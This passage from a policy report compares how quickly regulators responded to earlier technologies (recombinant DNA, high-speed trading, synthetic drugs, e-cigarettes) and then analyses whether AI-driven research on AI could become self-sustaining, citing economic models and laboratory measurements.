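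Neither argument helps much with very large or irreversible harms. A company can lose no more than it owns, so liability gives it little reason to guard against a disaster that costs a hundred times its value, and a court judgment can't undo the disaster. Hugging Face could sue over the breach, and a court could decide who is liable for an autonomous agent, but no court would have ordered OpenAI beforehand to prove that it could shut its agents down. The law has to impose such duties in advance for harms like these, because a legislature that waits for more evidence is relying on the first accident being small.

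## How did regulators fare with earlier fast-moving technologies?

American agencies publish the dates of their proposed and final rules, so anyone can measure how long an agency took once it had started work. That is only part of regulatory lag, because the dates don't show how long the problem had existed by then or whether firms obeyed the rule afterwards. Histories of particular technologies can provide that information.

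### How long American rules take

*Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 significant rules randomly selected from those that four agencies finished between January 2006 and May 2008. The rules took just over four years on average, counting from each agency's own estimate of when work began. The times ranged from eight months, for a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule on online forums for shareholders, to nearly 14 years, for a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule on the labelling that doctors consult before prescribing.

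The SEC's rules took just over one year on average, compared with just over three at the Department of Transportation, five and a half at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and seven at the FDA. Each average covers only four rules, so a single rule can change it a lot. Without the labelling rule, the FDA's would fall to under five years. GAO warns that the sample does not represent all agencies or all rules. It also found that a rule's complexity or size did not explain most of the variation, since some minor rules took about as long as major ones.

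The advocacy group Public Citizen got a lower figure for economically significant rules, roughly those that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. These rules took an average of about two and a half years, and almost four at the EPA, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). But Public Citizen started counting when a rule first appeared on the government's published agenda, and officials told GAO that staff sometimes work on an issue for years before a rulemaking formally begins.

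Workplace safety rules take longer still. The 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued from 1981 to 2010 took an average of seven years and nine months, according to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). More than half of that time passed before OSHA published a proposal. OSHA started work on a standard for construction scaffolds in 1977 and finished it in 1996. The fastest standard took 15 months and updated the exposure limits for hundreds of chemicals at once, but a court later threw it out because OSHA had not justified the limit for each chemical.

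The average would be higher if it included unfinished work. OSHA began developing a standard for silica dust, which scars the lungs, in 1997 and did not issue it until 2016.

Officials and outside experts gave GAO several reasons for the delays. Courts require OSHA to show that a standard is technically and economically feasible in each industry it affects. OSHA staff visit workplaces to collect this evidence, but usually only where the employer agrees. They can survey an industry instead, but designing the survey and getting White House approval takes at least a year. Managers also change priorities, which can delay a half-finished standard.

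Deadlines seem to help. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and these took an average of 55 months. The other 49 must therefore have averaged about 100. The deadlines probably explain only part of the difference, because Congress exempted at least three of the nine from some of the usual steps and may set deadlines mainly where people already agree on what to do.

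OSHA did act quickly once. The law that created it let it adopt existing industry standards without the normal procedure during its first two years, and it adopted many. Four decades later, GAO found that the vast majority had never been updated, even though machinery had changed. Rules adopted quickly can therefore still become obsolete if later changes have to go through the slow procedure.

### Have procedures slowed agencies down?

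Averages like these cannot confirm McGarity's ossification thesis, which blames procedure, because every rule in the samples went through that procedure. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) compares rulemaking at the Department of the Interior up to 1975 with the years after, when the stricter oversight by courts, presidents and Congress that McGarity complained of was in place. Yackee and Yackee collected 2,792 proposals on which the department sought public comment between 1950 and 1990, and searched for the final version of each. They chose Interior because its main agencies had existed throughout the period and regulated many subjects, from grazing to endangered species.

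Interior's yearly number of proposed rules rose by more than half, and the share that became final hardly changed, at 89 percent before and 88 percent after. If procedure had obstructed rulemaking, the department should have proposed fewer rules and abandoned more of them. Its agencies also did not publish noticeably more rules without asking for comments, although this part of the test was only preliminary.

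The Interior Department's rules took longer in the later period. Before 1976, about 80 percent were final within 200 days of the proposal and 90 percent within a year. Later, 40 percent were final within 200 days and 65 percent within a year, and it took two years to reach 90 percent. Yackee and Yackee still call the evidence for ossification weak, because they judge the delay by McGarity's standards. He described one to two years as usual in the 1960s and five years as troubling, and fewer than 1 percent of Interior's rules took five years.

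Some of the extra time may also have improved the rules. Final rules from the National Park Service grew from an average of 849 words to 4,014, partly because the service had begun to answer public comments in detail, whereas in 1959 it could address them all in one sentence.

*Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010), an earlier study by the same pair, covered every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006. It found that procedural requirements did not generally delay rules and might even speed them up, although the effect could reverse for proposals that had long been pending. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) mentions a similar result from 1992, when Kerwin and Furlong found hardly any link between White House review and how long 150 EPA rules took. These correlations may hide some of the delay that requirements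 cause, because an agency may push hardest for the rules it cares about most, and those rules also tend to trigger the most requirements.

Pierce (2014), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, objects that the Interior study began timing rules too late. Courts expect a proposal to be close to the final rule, so agencies do much of the work before publishing the proposal, and Pierce says that studies which include this work put the total at six to eight years. He also objects that most of the Interior rules did not have large economic stakes, while supporters of the ossification thesis had applied it only to rules that did, not to uncontroversial ones.

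The OSHA figures support him on both points. More than half of the time came before the proposal, and the 39 months after it were still far more than most Interior rules needed. But the figures give less support to the claim that rulemaking has slowed. OSHA's average was 70 months in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s, with no clear trend, even though Congress and presidents kept adding requirements from 1980 onwards.

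Pierce suggests going back further, to the years before 1906, when courts rarely reviewed what agencies did. His example is the Steamboat Act of 1852, which took five years to reduce boiler explosions. The federal auto safety agency later took twenty years to deal with a single well-known hazard. But boiler explosions had been killing steamboat passengers since the 1810s, and a weak law of 1838 had failed to stop the deaths. Regulation therefore lagged the first deaths by about forty years, and rulemaking procedure cannot explain the delay because hardly any existed then.

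State agencies may be faster than federal ones. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 agency leaders and concluded that fears about procedural oversight "may be exaggerated", though officials may be biased about their own speed.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Routine rules are made fairly quickly, but contested ones take a long time, whatever the cause. A rule that restricts a powerful new industry will be contested, so three years from the first sign of a problem to an enforced rule is an optimistic guess for the United States.

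### Four technologies

The dates below begin with the technology itself, whereas rulemaking records begin when an official starts work on a problem. Some of the dates are matters of judgment, especially those in the last column, because a government can enforce one part of a rule long before another.

| Technology | First use | First warning | First rule | Effective enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
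| Recombinant DNA (US) | 1972 | 1971 | June 1976 | 1976 for federally funded laboratories |
| High-speed trading (US) | About 2000 | 2009 | June 2010 | 2010 for trading pauses, 2020 to 2024 for the audit trail |
| Synthetic cannabis (UK) | Mid-2000s | 2008 | December 2009 | 2016 for sales in shops, never for street sales |
| E-cigarettes (US) | About 2007 | 2009 | August 2016 | From 2021, and still partial |

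### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put off that step. His group joined the DNA in a test tube in 1972 but did not put it into bacteria. A year later, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed that bacteria would copy foreign DNA as they multiplied, and their method was simple enough for many laboratories to use.

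In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the experiments they considered most dangerous, such as making bacteria resistant to new antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions matched to each experiment's risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned a few experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. Riskier work also required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

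The guidelines came almost two years after the public letter, which was fast for such a technical subject. The NIH did not need a new law, because it could attach conditions to its grants. In 1977 a San Francisco team trying to clone the insulin gene found that it had used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had certified it. The team destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved piece of DNA. The guidelines did not cover private companies, although most said they would follow them. In 1977 and 1978 Congress considered more than a dozen bills to cover these companies and passed none.

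The feared harm never appeared, and the NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1979. Because the rules may not have been needed, this outcome is little evidence of how well they would have worked if the experiments had been as dangerous as people feared, though the scientists did act responsibly and the episode is usually described as a success. Another worry is that the moratorium restrained only people who wanted to be safe. At about the same time, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that secretly used genetic engineering to try to make better biological weapons.

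### High-speed trading

High-speed trading firms use computers to buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. They grew quickly as American exchanges became electronic, and by 2009 they accounted for at least half of all trading in US shares, by most estimates. Senator Ted Kaufman asked the SEC that year to review the practice, and in January 2010 the agency invited public comments on how the market had changed.

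On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell to about 9 percent below the previous day's close, mostly within a few minutes, and then quickly regained most of the loss. Some shares briefly traded for one cent. On 10 June, five weeks after this "flash crash", the SEC approved the first remedy, under which exchanges would pause trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10 percent within five minutes.

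The SEC could act this fast partly because the whole market had watched the crash, so nobody had to prove there was a problem. All public trading in shares went through a few exchanges and trading venues, which could add the pause to their own software. They already used market-wide circuit breakers, introduced after the 1987 crash, and the SEC already had the power to approve changes to exchange rules. It also started the pauses as a pilot limited to companies in the S&P 500, so a mistake would have been easy to correct.

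The SEC made mistakes that it had to correct. In 2013 it replaced the trading pauses with price limits. On one volatile morning in August 2015, the new system halted trading nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth.

After the 2010 flash crash, regulators found it much harder to work out what had happened than to stop it from happening again. Each exchange kept its own records, and investigators needed almost five months to publish an explanation of a crash that had lasted about half an hour. Within three weeks of the crash, the SEC proposed a single database of every order, called the consolidated audit trail. It adopted the rule in 2012 but didn't approve the industry's detailed plan until 2016. The exchanges dismissed their first contractor in 2019, and brokers began to report orders in 2020. The last major requirements, which covered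 customer information, took full effect in 2024. In 2025 the SEC waived the reporting of customers' names because of worries about data breaches.

The same regulator introduced the pauses and the audit trail in the same industry after the same crisis, but the pauses took five weeks and the audit trail took between ten and fourteen years. Much of the difference comes from the rules themselves. An exchange could add a pause with a small software change, and traders benefited directly. The audit trail required hundreds of firms to agree on a common format, who would pay and how to protect the data, and it mainly benefited investigators. Governments should therefore expect rules that collect detailed data from an industry to take much longer than rules that only halt its activity in an emergency.

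### New psychoactive drugs

Makers of new psychoactive drugs take an illegal drug, or a compound from the research literature, and alter the molecule. Most drug laws list the substances they forbid, so a new molecule is usually legal until a government adds it to the list.

In the mid-2000s, shops in several European countries began to sell herbal mixtures called Spice, officially as incense. Users noticed that the effect resembled that of cannabis, but a German laboratory traced it to JWH-018, a compound that an American chemist had made for research, only in December 2008. Germany banned JWH-018 in January 2009, which is about as fast as regulation gets, but the ban made little difference. About four weeks after it took effect, chemists found a close relative, JWH-073, in new products.

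A simple model shows why faster bans would not have helped much. Suppose a government takes L months to ban each new drug after it goes on sale, and sellers take S months after the ban to replace it. Then a legal version is on sale for a share L/(L + S) of the time. If S is one month, a government that takes a year leaves a legal drug on the market 92 percent of the time. Cutting L to three months only reduces this to 75 percent, and cutting it to one month, as fast as the sellers, still leaves it at 50 percent. If sellers prepare the next drug before the ban arrives, a legal version is always on sale.

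The alternative is to ban many compounds at once. Britain used generic definitions, which cover every compound with a certain core structure and specified kinds of additions to it. It applied one to synthetic cannabis in December 2009 and another to mephedrone, a stimulant, and its chemical relatives in April 2010. Sellers found molecules outside the definitions. They were soon selling naphyrone, a related stimulant outside the April definition, as a replacement, and the government had to ban it separately in July. The European Union's early-warning system recorded 24 new drugs in 2009 and 101 in 2014.

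The mephedrone ban also illustrates the danger of relying on a crisis for evidence. In March 2010 newspapers blamed the drug for the deaths of two young men in Scunthorpe, and Parliament approved the ban within weeks. Tests later found that neither man had taken it. (Mephedrone did harm other users, so the ban may still have been right.)

Ireland in 2010 and Britain in 2016 went further and banned the sale of almost any substance that affects the mind, with exemptions for things like alcohol, caffeine and medicines. Sellers could not get around these laws by changing a molecule. Shops in both countries largely stopped selling the drugs openly, but prosecutors had to prove that a substance was psychoactive, which Irish police found difficult. In Britain, two trials over nitrous oxide collapsed in 2017 because of doubts about whether the gas was an exempt medicine. An appeal court later settled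 the question.

The effect on harm is less clear. Deaths involving new psychoactive drugs in England and Wales fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, but rose to 125 in 2018. Synthetic cannabis stayed common in prisons and among homeless people, who bought it from dealers. The broad ban solved the problem of lists going out of date, but it gave the police no better way to find sellers.

### E-cigarettes

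E-cigarettes reached the United States from China in about 2007, and the FDA soon tried to stop them by holding shipments at the border as unapproved drug-delivery devices. In July 2009, it warned that it had found toxic chemicals in some samples. Congress had given the FDA authority over tobacco products that June, but the law immediately covered only cigarettes, roll-your-own tobacco and smokeless tobacco. The FDA had to issue a rule to include other tobacco products.

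Two importers challenged the FDA in court, and in December 2010 an appeals court held that e-cigarettes were tobacco products unless the seller made medical claims for them. The FDA then had to write a rule to regulate them as tobacco products. It announced its intention in April 2011, published a proposal in April 2014 and issued the final rule in May 2016. Until the rule took effect that August, there was no federal minimum age for buying an e-cigarette, although most states had set one.

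The lag continued after the rule. E-cigarettes already on the market could stay there while their makers applied for permission, and the FDA postponed the application deadline from 2018 to 2022. A group of paediatricians and health organisations sued, and a judge moved the deadline up to 2020. By then the market had changed. Juul, a small device with a strong dose of nicotine, had gone on sale in 2015, and the share of high school students who had used an e-cigarette in the past month had risen from 1.5 percent in 2011 to 27.5 percent in 2019. Makers applied for permission to sell more than six million products. The FDA authorized the first in October 2021, about fourteen years after e-cigarettes had gone on sale.

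Sellers also behaved rather like the drug makers. When the FDA cracked down on flavoured cartridges in early 2020, it left out disposable e-cigarettes, and young users moved to those. A leading disposable brand then switched to synthetic nicotine, which seemed to fall outside the law because it did not come from tobacco. Congress extended the law to cover it in 2022, but in 2025 unauthorized disposables, mostly from China, still made up a large part of the market.

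An earlier rule would not necessarily have been better. If the FDA had won in court in 2010, it would probably have removed nearly all e-cigarettes from the market, and clinical trials have since found that they help some adult smokers quit. Use among high school students also fell to 7.8 percent by 2024. But a basic age limit and marketing rules would have restricted adult smokers very little, and there was no good reason for these measures to wait until 2016. The FDA's main problem was that it could not use even its simplest powers until one slow rule took effect.

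### What made the difference?

| | Recombinant DNA | High-speed trading | New psychoactive drugs | E-cigarettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few laboratories at first, many of them in contact | Hundreds of firms, but few exchanges | Many makers and sellers, often anonymous | Some large brands, thousands of small makers and importers |
| Visibility of harm | None seen, only predicted | Obvious within minutes, though the cause was not | Poisonings visible, responsible drug often unknown | Youth use visible in surveys, long-term effects unknown |
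| Concentration of supply | High, with one main funder | High, at the exchanges | Low | Moderate at first, then low |
| Existing legal authority | Strong over grants, none over private firms | Broad | Mostly limited to listed substances | Disputed until 2010, then dependent on a new rule |
| What shortened the lag | Scientists raised the alarm, and no statute was needed | A public crash, a precedent and a pilot scheme | Quick listing and broad definitions | A court-ordered deadline |
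| What lengthened it | Congress never covered private firms | Cost, data security and the need for agreement | Constant substitution | Litigation, slow rulemaking, postponements and substitution |

The speed of the technology explains little about how quickly regulators responded. High-speed trading was the fastest of the four and got its first rule within weeks of the crash, while e-cigarettes changed over years and did not get one until 2016. Regulators' existing legal authority seems to have mattered more. The NIH and the SEC could act without asking Congress, whereas the FDA first had to fight over which law applied.

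Regulation worked best when the activity had to pass through a few points that the government controlled or supervised. Researchers who wanted NIH grants had to meet the agency's conditions, and every public trade in shares went through a venue that the SEC supervised. By 2016 the British government had ample legal power over drugs, but sellers could operate without its permission or knowledge. The date of the first rule can therefore be a misleading measure of success. Britain restricted synthetic cannabis about a year after the first warning, far sooner than the FDA restricted e-cigarettes, but people still buy it on the street.

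The time regulators had before harm became permanent also matters. After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled about 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, so even a slower SEC would have had time to prevent lasting damage from another crash of that kind. An overdose can't be undone that way, and Britain's lag for new drugs was too long even when it lasted only a few months, because some of the harm happened before anybody had identified the molecule.

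Frontier AI resembles more than one of these cases. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, which makes them easier for regulators to reach than drug makers. But no American agency has the kind of powers over them that the SEC has over exchanges. And once a company publishes a model's weights, the people who copy and modify the model are about as scattered as the sellers of Spice.

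Four cases cannot establish any of this firmly. Five features that can each be favourable or unfavourable make 32 combinations, and the cases cover at most four. The NIH and the SEC also had both strong authority and concentrated targets, so these histories cannot show how much each feature contributed. The comparison between the trading pauses and the audit trail is more informative because the agency and the crisis were the same, but it is only one comparison.

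The cases are also not a random sample. People remember Asilomar for the scientists' unusual restraint and e-cigarettes because so many teenagers took them up. Hardly anyone writes the history of a food additive that officials tested and approved on time, so well-known cases probably make regulation look less reliable than it is. GAO's samples have a different bias because they include only finished rules, which leaves out technologies that never got one. Neither kind of evidence includes products that a hasty rule kept off the market, so we learn more from both about the harm from late regulation than about the harm from premature regulation.

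## How does AI speed up research on AI itself?

In all four cases, people did the research that changed the technology. AI companies now use AI models to do part of their research, so each model can help build the next one. If this speeds up progress, future doublings will take less time than past ones did, and regulators will have less time to prevent lasting harm than they expect. Whether progress speeds up depends on a feedback loop that economists have only recently tried to measure.

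### The feedback loop

A company can build a more capable model by using more computing power or by finding better methods, such as a new model design, cleaner training data or faster code. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company needs only half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and by 2026 better methods had cut the time it takes to train a model to the same level by a factor of 700, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

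The loop has three steps:

1. A capable model helps with research by writing code, running experiments and finding out why something failed.
2. The research raises algorithmic efficiency.
3. With higher efficiency, the same computing power yields a more capable model, which helps with the next round of research.

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described an extreme version of AI speeding up AI research. He argued that if people built a machine that surpassed them at every intellectual task, it would also surpass them at designing machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Today the term usually means that AI doing AI research compresses years of progress into months or less. Some economists, including Cunningham and his co-authors, reserve it for capability that goes to infinity in finite time.

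People also call the loop recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about when that term applies. According to a METR note by two of the paper's authors, some people use it for any process in which AI models help build better ones, while others use it only for faster-than-exponential growth or for AI that improves itself without human help. The paper focuses instead on self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up while the number of human researchers, computing power and other outside inputs stay the same. Automation alone doesn't guarantee this. An AI that did all the research itself could still progress more and more slowly if improvements became harder to find, so Good's "unquestionably" was too strong.

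### Ideas that get harder to find

The economist Charles Jones published a standard model of this problem in 1995. Applied to AI, it is

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is its rate of improvement and L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is below 1 if additional researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

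Ȧ/A = L^λ / A^β

If β is positive, growth slows as A rises, unless L rises too. For example, if λ and β both equal 1 and a field doubles its efficiency with the same number of researchers, its efficiency would then grow half as fast, and the field would need twice as many researchers to return to the old rate. If β were negative, each improvement would make the next one easier, and growth would speed up without any more researchers.

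Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in 2020 that ideas were getting harder to find in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Studies of software and AI algorithms also suggest that progress slows if research effort stays constant. In the past, companies made up for this by hiring more researchers. The loop in which AI speeds up AI research could sustain itself only if better models supplied that extra effort instead.

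### When does acceleration sustain itself?

To find out when that would happen, Cunningham and his co-authors replace L with total research effort, R, which combines human researchers, AI models and computing power for experiments. The growth rate becomes R^λ/A^β. Suppose a 1 percent rise in efficiency raises capability by k percent, and a 1 percent rise in capability raises research effort by s percent. (Economists call such numbers elasticities.) A 1 percent rise in efficiency then raises R^λ by λsk percent and A^β by β percent. Growth speeds up if λsk is greater than β, which is the same as

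(λ/β) × s × k > 1

The ratio λ/β is the return to research. If the product of the three terms is below 1, research is still faster than it would be without AI, but progress slows unless companies keep adding people and computing power. If the product is exactly 1, growth is exponential.

The return to research seems to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year while staff numbers at frontier companies and computing power for experiments have also grown about threefold a year. The paper uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate k at about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For acceleration to sustain itself, s must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional point on the index must then make research about 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus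 4.7, so switching to it would have needed to make the company's research about 15 percent more productive to meet this threshold.

The paper makes a rough estimate of what a point is really worth. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any more productive, and one well-known trial found that it slowed them down. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff thought they were getting about four times as much done with AI as without it. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so the product is

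1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59

and acceleration would not yet sustain itself. For example, suppose efficiency doubles. With a return to research of 1, research effort must also double to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. The index rises by 4.5 points, which at 9 percent each increases effort by only about 47 percent, and people and additional computing power have to provide the rest. To reach the threshold, the gain over those 16 points would have had to be about twelvefold instead of fourfold.

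### How reliable is the estimate?

The most doubtful number is s, for which the paper acknowledges having almost no evidence. Its 9 percent figure depends on employees' guesses about their own productivity, and it describes the fourfold figure as very likely too high. The employees were also judging a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4-fold to twofold.

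The return to research is uncertain too. One estimate from 2026 that covers all the methods companies use to develop a model, including those they apply after the main training run, has efficiency rising tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still grew threefold, the return to research would be about 2.1. Putting these alternatives into the formula gives the following products:

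| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The 0.56 is the paper's own case without rounding. Only one combination passes the threshold, and it probably overstates the gain. The survey asked how much more people produced, but research also takes computing power. By one estimate, researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If people's share of research effort is also a third, making them four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold. The two products in the bottom row then fall to 0.19 and 0.39.

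However, the 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and the gain per point has probably been rising. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the gain per point began at zero in February 2025 and rose steadily, the gain from the last point would have been about 17 percent, which is above the threshold. The calibration is therefore fairly good evidence that acceleration has not been self-sustaining on average since early 2025, but weak evidence about the newest models.

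OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth would make total effort grow faster than threefold a year, which lowers the estimated return to research. But it also suggests that researchers find the agents increasingly useful, which would raise s. In their note for METR, the two authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

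### Bottlenecks

Even if the product is above 1, it might not stay there, because the three terms can change. If AI did nine tenths of all research work instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their current speed, research would become only ten times faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which presents the company's internal data, reports that human code review became a bottleneck when Claude began to produce code faster than people could check it. Choosing which problems to work on may become another bottleneck, since Anthropic concedes that its models still have much worse judgment about goals than experienced researchers.

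Computing power may be a harder limit. A researcher with a good idea still has to train models to see if it works, and a proper test can require a large model. By one estimate, only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of models it released, and most of the rest went into experiments. If ten times as many AI researchers had to share the same chips, many would be waiting for results. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu studied how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

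Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that many of the methods that raised efficiency helped large training runs much more than small ones. If companies stopped increasing the computing power they use, such methods might bring little further progress, however many AI discovered. But companies may have looked for methods that suit large runs because they expected their runs to grow. If computing power were fixed, AI researchers might instead look for methods that work well on a small scale.

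Data could also run short. Removing low-quality text from training data gives developers only a one-time gain. But they may be able to produce more of the practice tasks used in later training, and AI can help design them.

Progress in AI could also stall because AI improves only some parts of the process. Suppose training a model has two stages that take equal computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total falls from 2 units to 1.01, so overall efficiency almost doubles, but it could never more than double without progress on the other stage. Cunningham and his co-authors expect such imbalances to cause "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows down.

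Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, and these produce better models. The calibration leaves out this loop, which could make acceleration self-sustaining even if research alone would not. But the loop takes longer because companies have to build data centres, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

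### The reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a very similar threshold. He defines a reproduction number for AI research, much like the one epidemiologists use for the average number of people that one patient infects:

R_AI = χa/σ

Here a measures how strongly better AI research ability raises the productivity of later research if nothing obstructs the gain. The fraction χ is the part of this gain that reaches the next model after testing, training and deployment. The hardening rate, σ, measures how quickly further progress gets more difficult. Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if R_AI is above 1, while the effect fades from cycle to cycle if R_AI is below 1. In the terms used earlier, σ corresponds to β, and χa corresponds roughly to λsk.

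Burtsev's main addition is the delay before an improvement speeds up research, since developers must first build it into a new model and researchers must start using that model. If this cycle takes τ years, the extra progress can't grow faster than ln(R_AI)/τ a year, no matter how much a company spends. With a reproduction number (R_AI) of 1.5, the extra progress takes at least ten months to double if the cycle is six months, and at least twenty if it is a year. Anything that lengthens the cycle, such as a requirement to test a model before a company uses it for research, would therefore slow the loop even if it didn't affect the quality of the research.

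Burtsev simulates how different amounts of feedback would affect the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many kinds of tasks, and from there to superintelligence. He sets the first row below to match expert surveys that put AGI around 2050. The peak reproduction numbers follow from his parameters.

| Peak reproduction number | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
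|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24 | 72 |
| 0.2 | 21 | 53 |
| 1.1 | 13 | 12 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These scenarios are not forecasts, because nobody has measured a, χ or σ, and the positions of AGI and superintelligence on Burtsev's scale are illustrative. In these scenarios, feedback far below the threshold still brings superintelligence 22 years closer, and a reproduction number just above 1 causes no sudden jump. The number always falls below 1 again eventually, because progress gets harder as AI models approach the limits of current methods. A scientific breakthrough could move those limits.

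The threshold would be a poor warning sign for regulators because progress can speed up a lot before AI research reaches it, and just afterwards the acceleration may look like ordinary growth. More money and computing power can also speed up progress without changing R_AI, so rapid progress doesn't prove that AI research has passed the threshold.

A regulator that assessed each company separately could also miss improvements that build up across companies. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and every improvement at one also helps the other with a strength of 0.4, through publications, staff who change jobs or tools that both use. Their joint reproduction number is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. Because this is above 1, improvements build up across the two companies, even though neither could sustain this alone.

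### What the laboratories measure

Since none of these models has good inputs, the best direct evidence comes from AI companies, which mostly collect and judge it themselves. Anthropic reported that over 80 percent of the lines of production code it merged in May 2026 could be traced to Claude, up from a few percent before February 2025. Its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code can be useless or harmful.

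The fourfold figure in the calibration comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees. They estimated how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, and the median answer was four times. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Anthropic's tests of research skill are more objective, but narrower. In one, a model has to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview did so about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns that this doesn't mean real training got 52 times faster, since the result depends on how inefficient the starting code was.

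In April 2026 Anthropic gave its agents an open research problem: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents had to close the gap between the strong model's performance under weak supervision and its performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method did not transfer well to full-sized models.

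To test judgment, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions where a person had chosen a direction that turned out badly, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude that could see how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the person's choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the company's best model of November 2025. Because the test used only moments when the researchers had chosen badly, it doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than they do overall. At 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

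In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", meaning it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and nothing Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

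The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic built the index. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then assigned the automation levels. This means that Claude models rated how much of the work Claude did. There is no particular reason to suspect a large error, but outsiders would need to rate a sample of the tasks themselves to check.

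The rise from under 1 to 26 percent may also look more sudden than the underlying change was, because a task counts only once it moves from AL3 to AL4. And the index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. If the 26 percent took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the other work.

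OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed. According to figures OpenAI released later, its agents failed at about two thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the system probably can't do most tasks that take days. In the six months before the announcement, over half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

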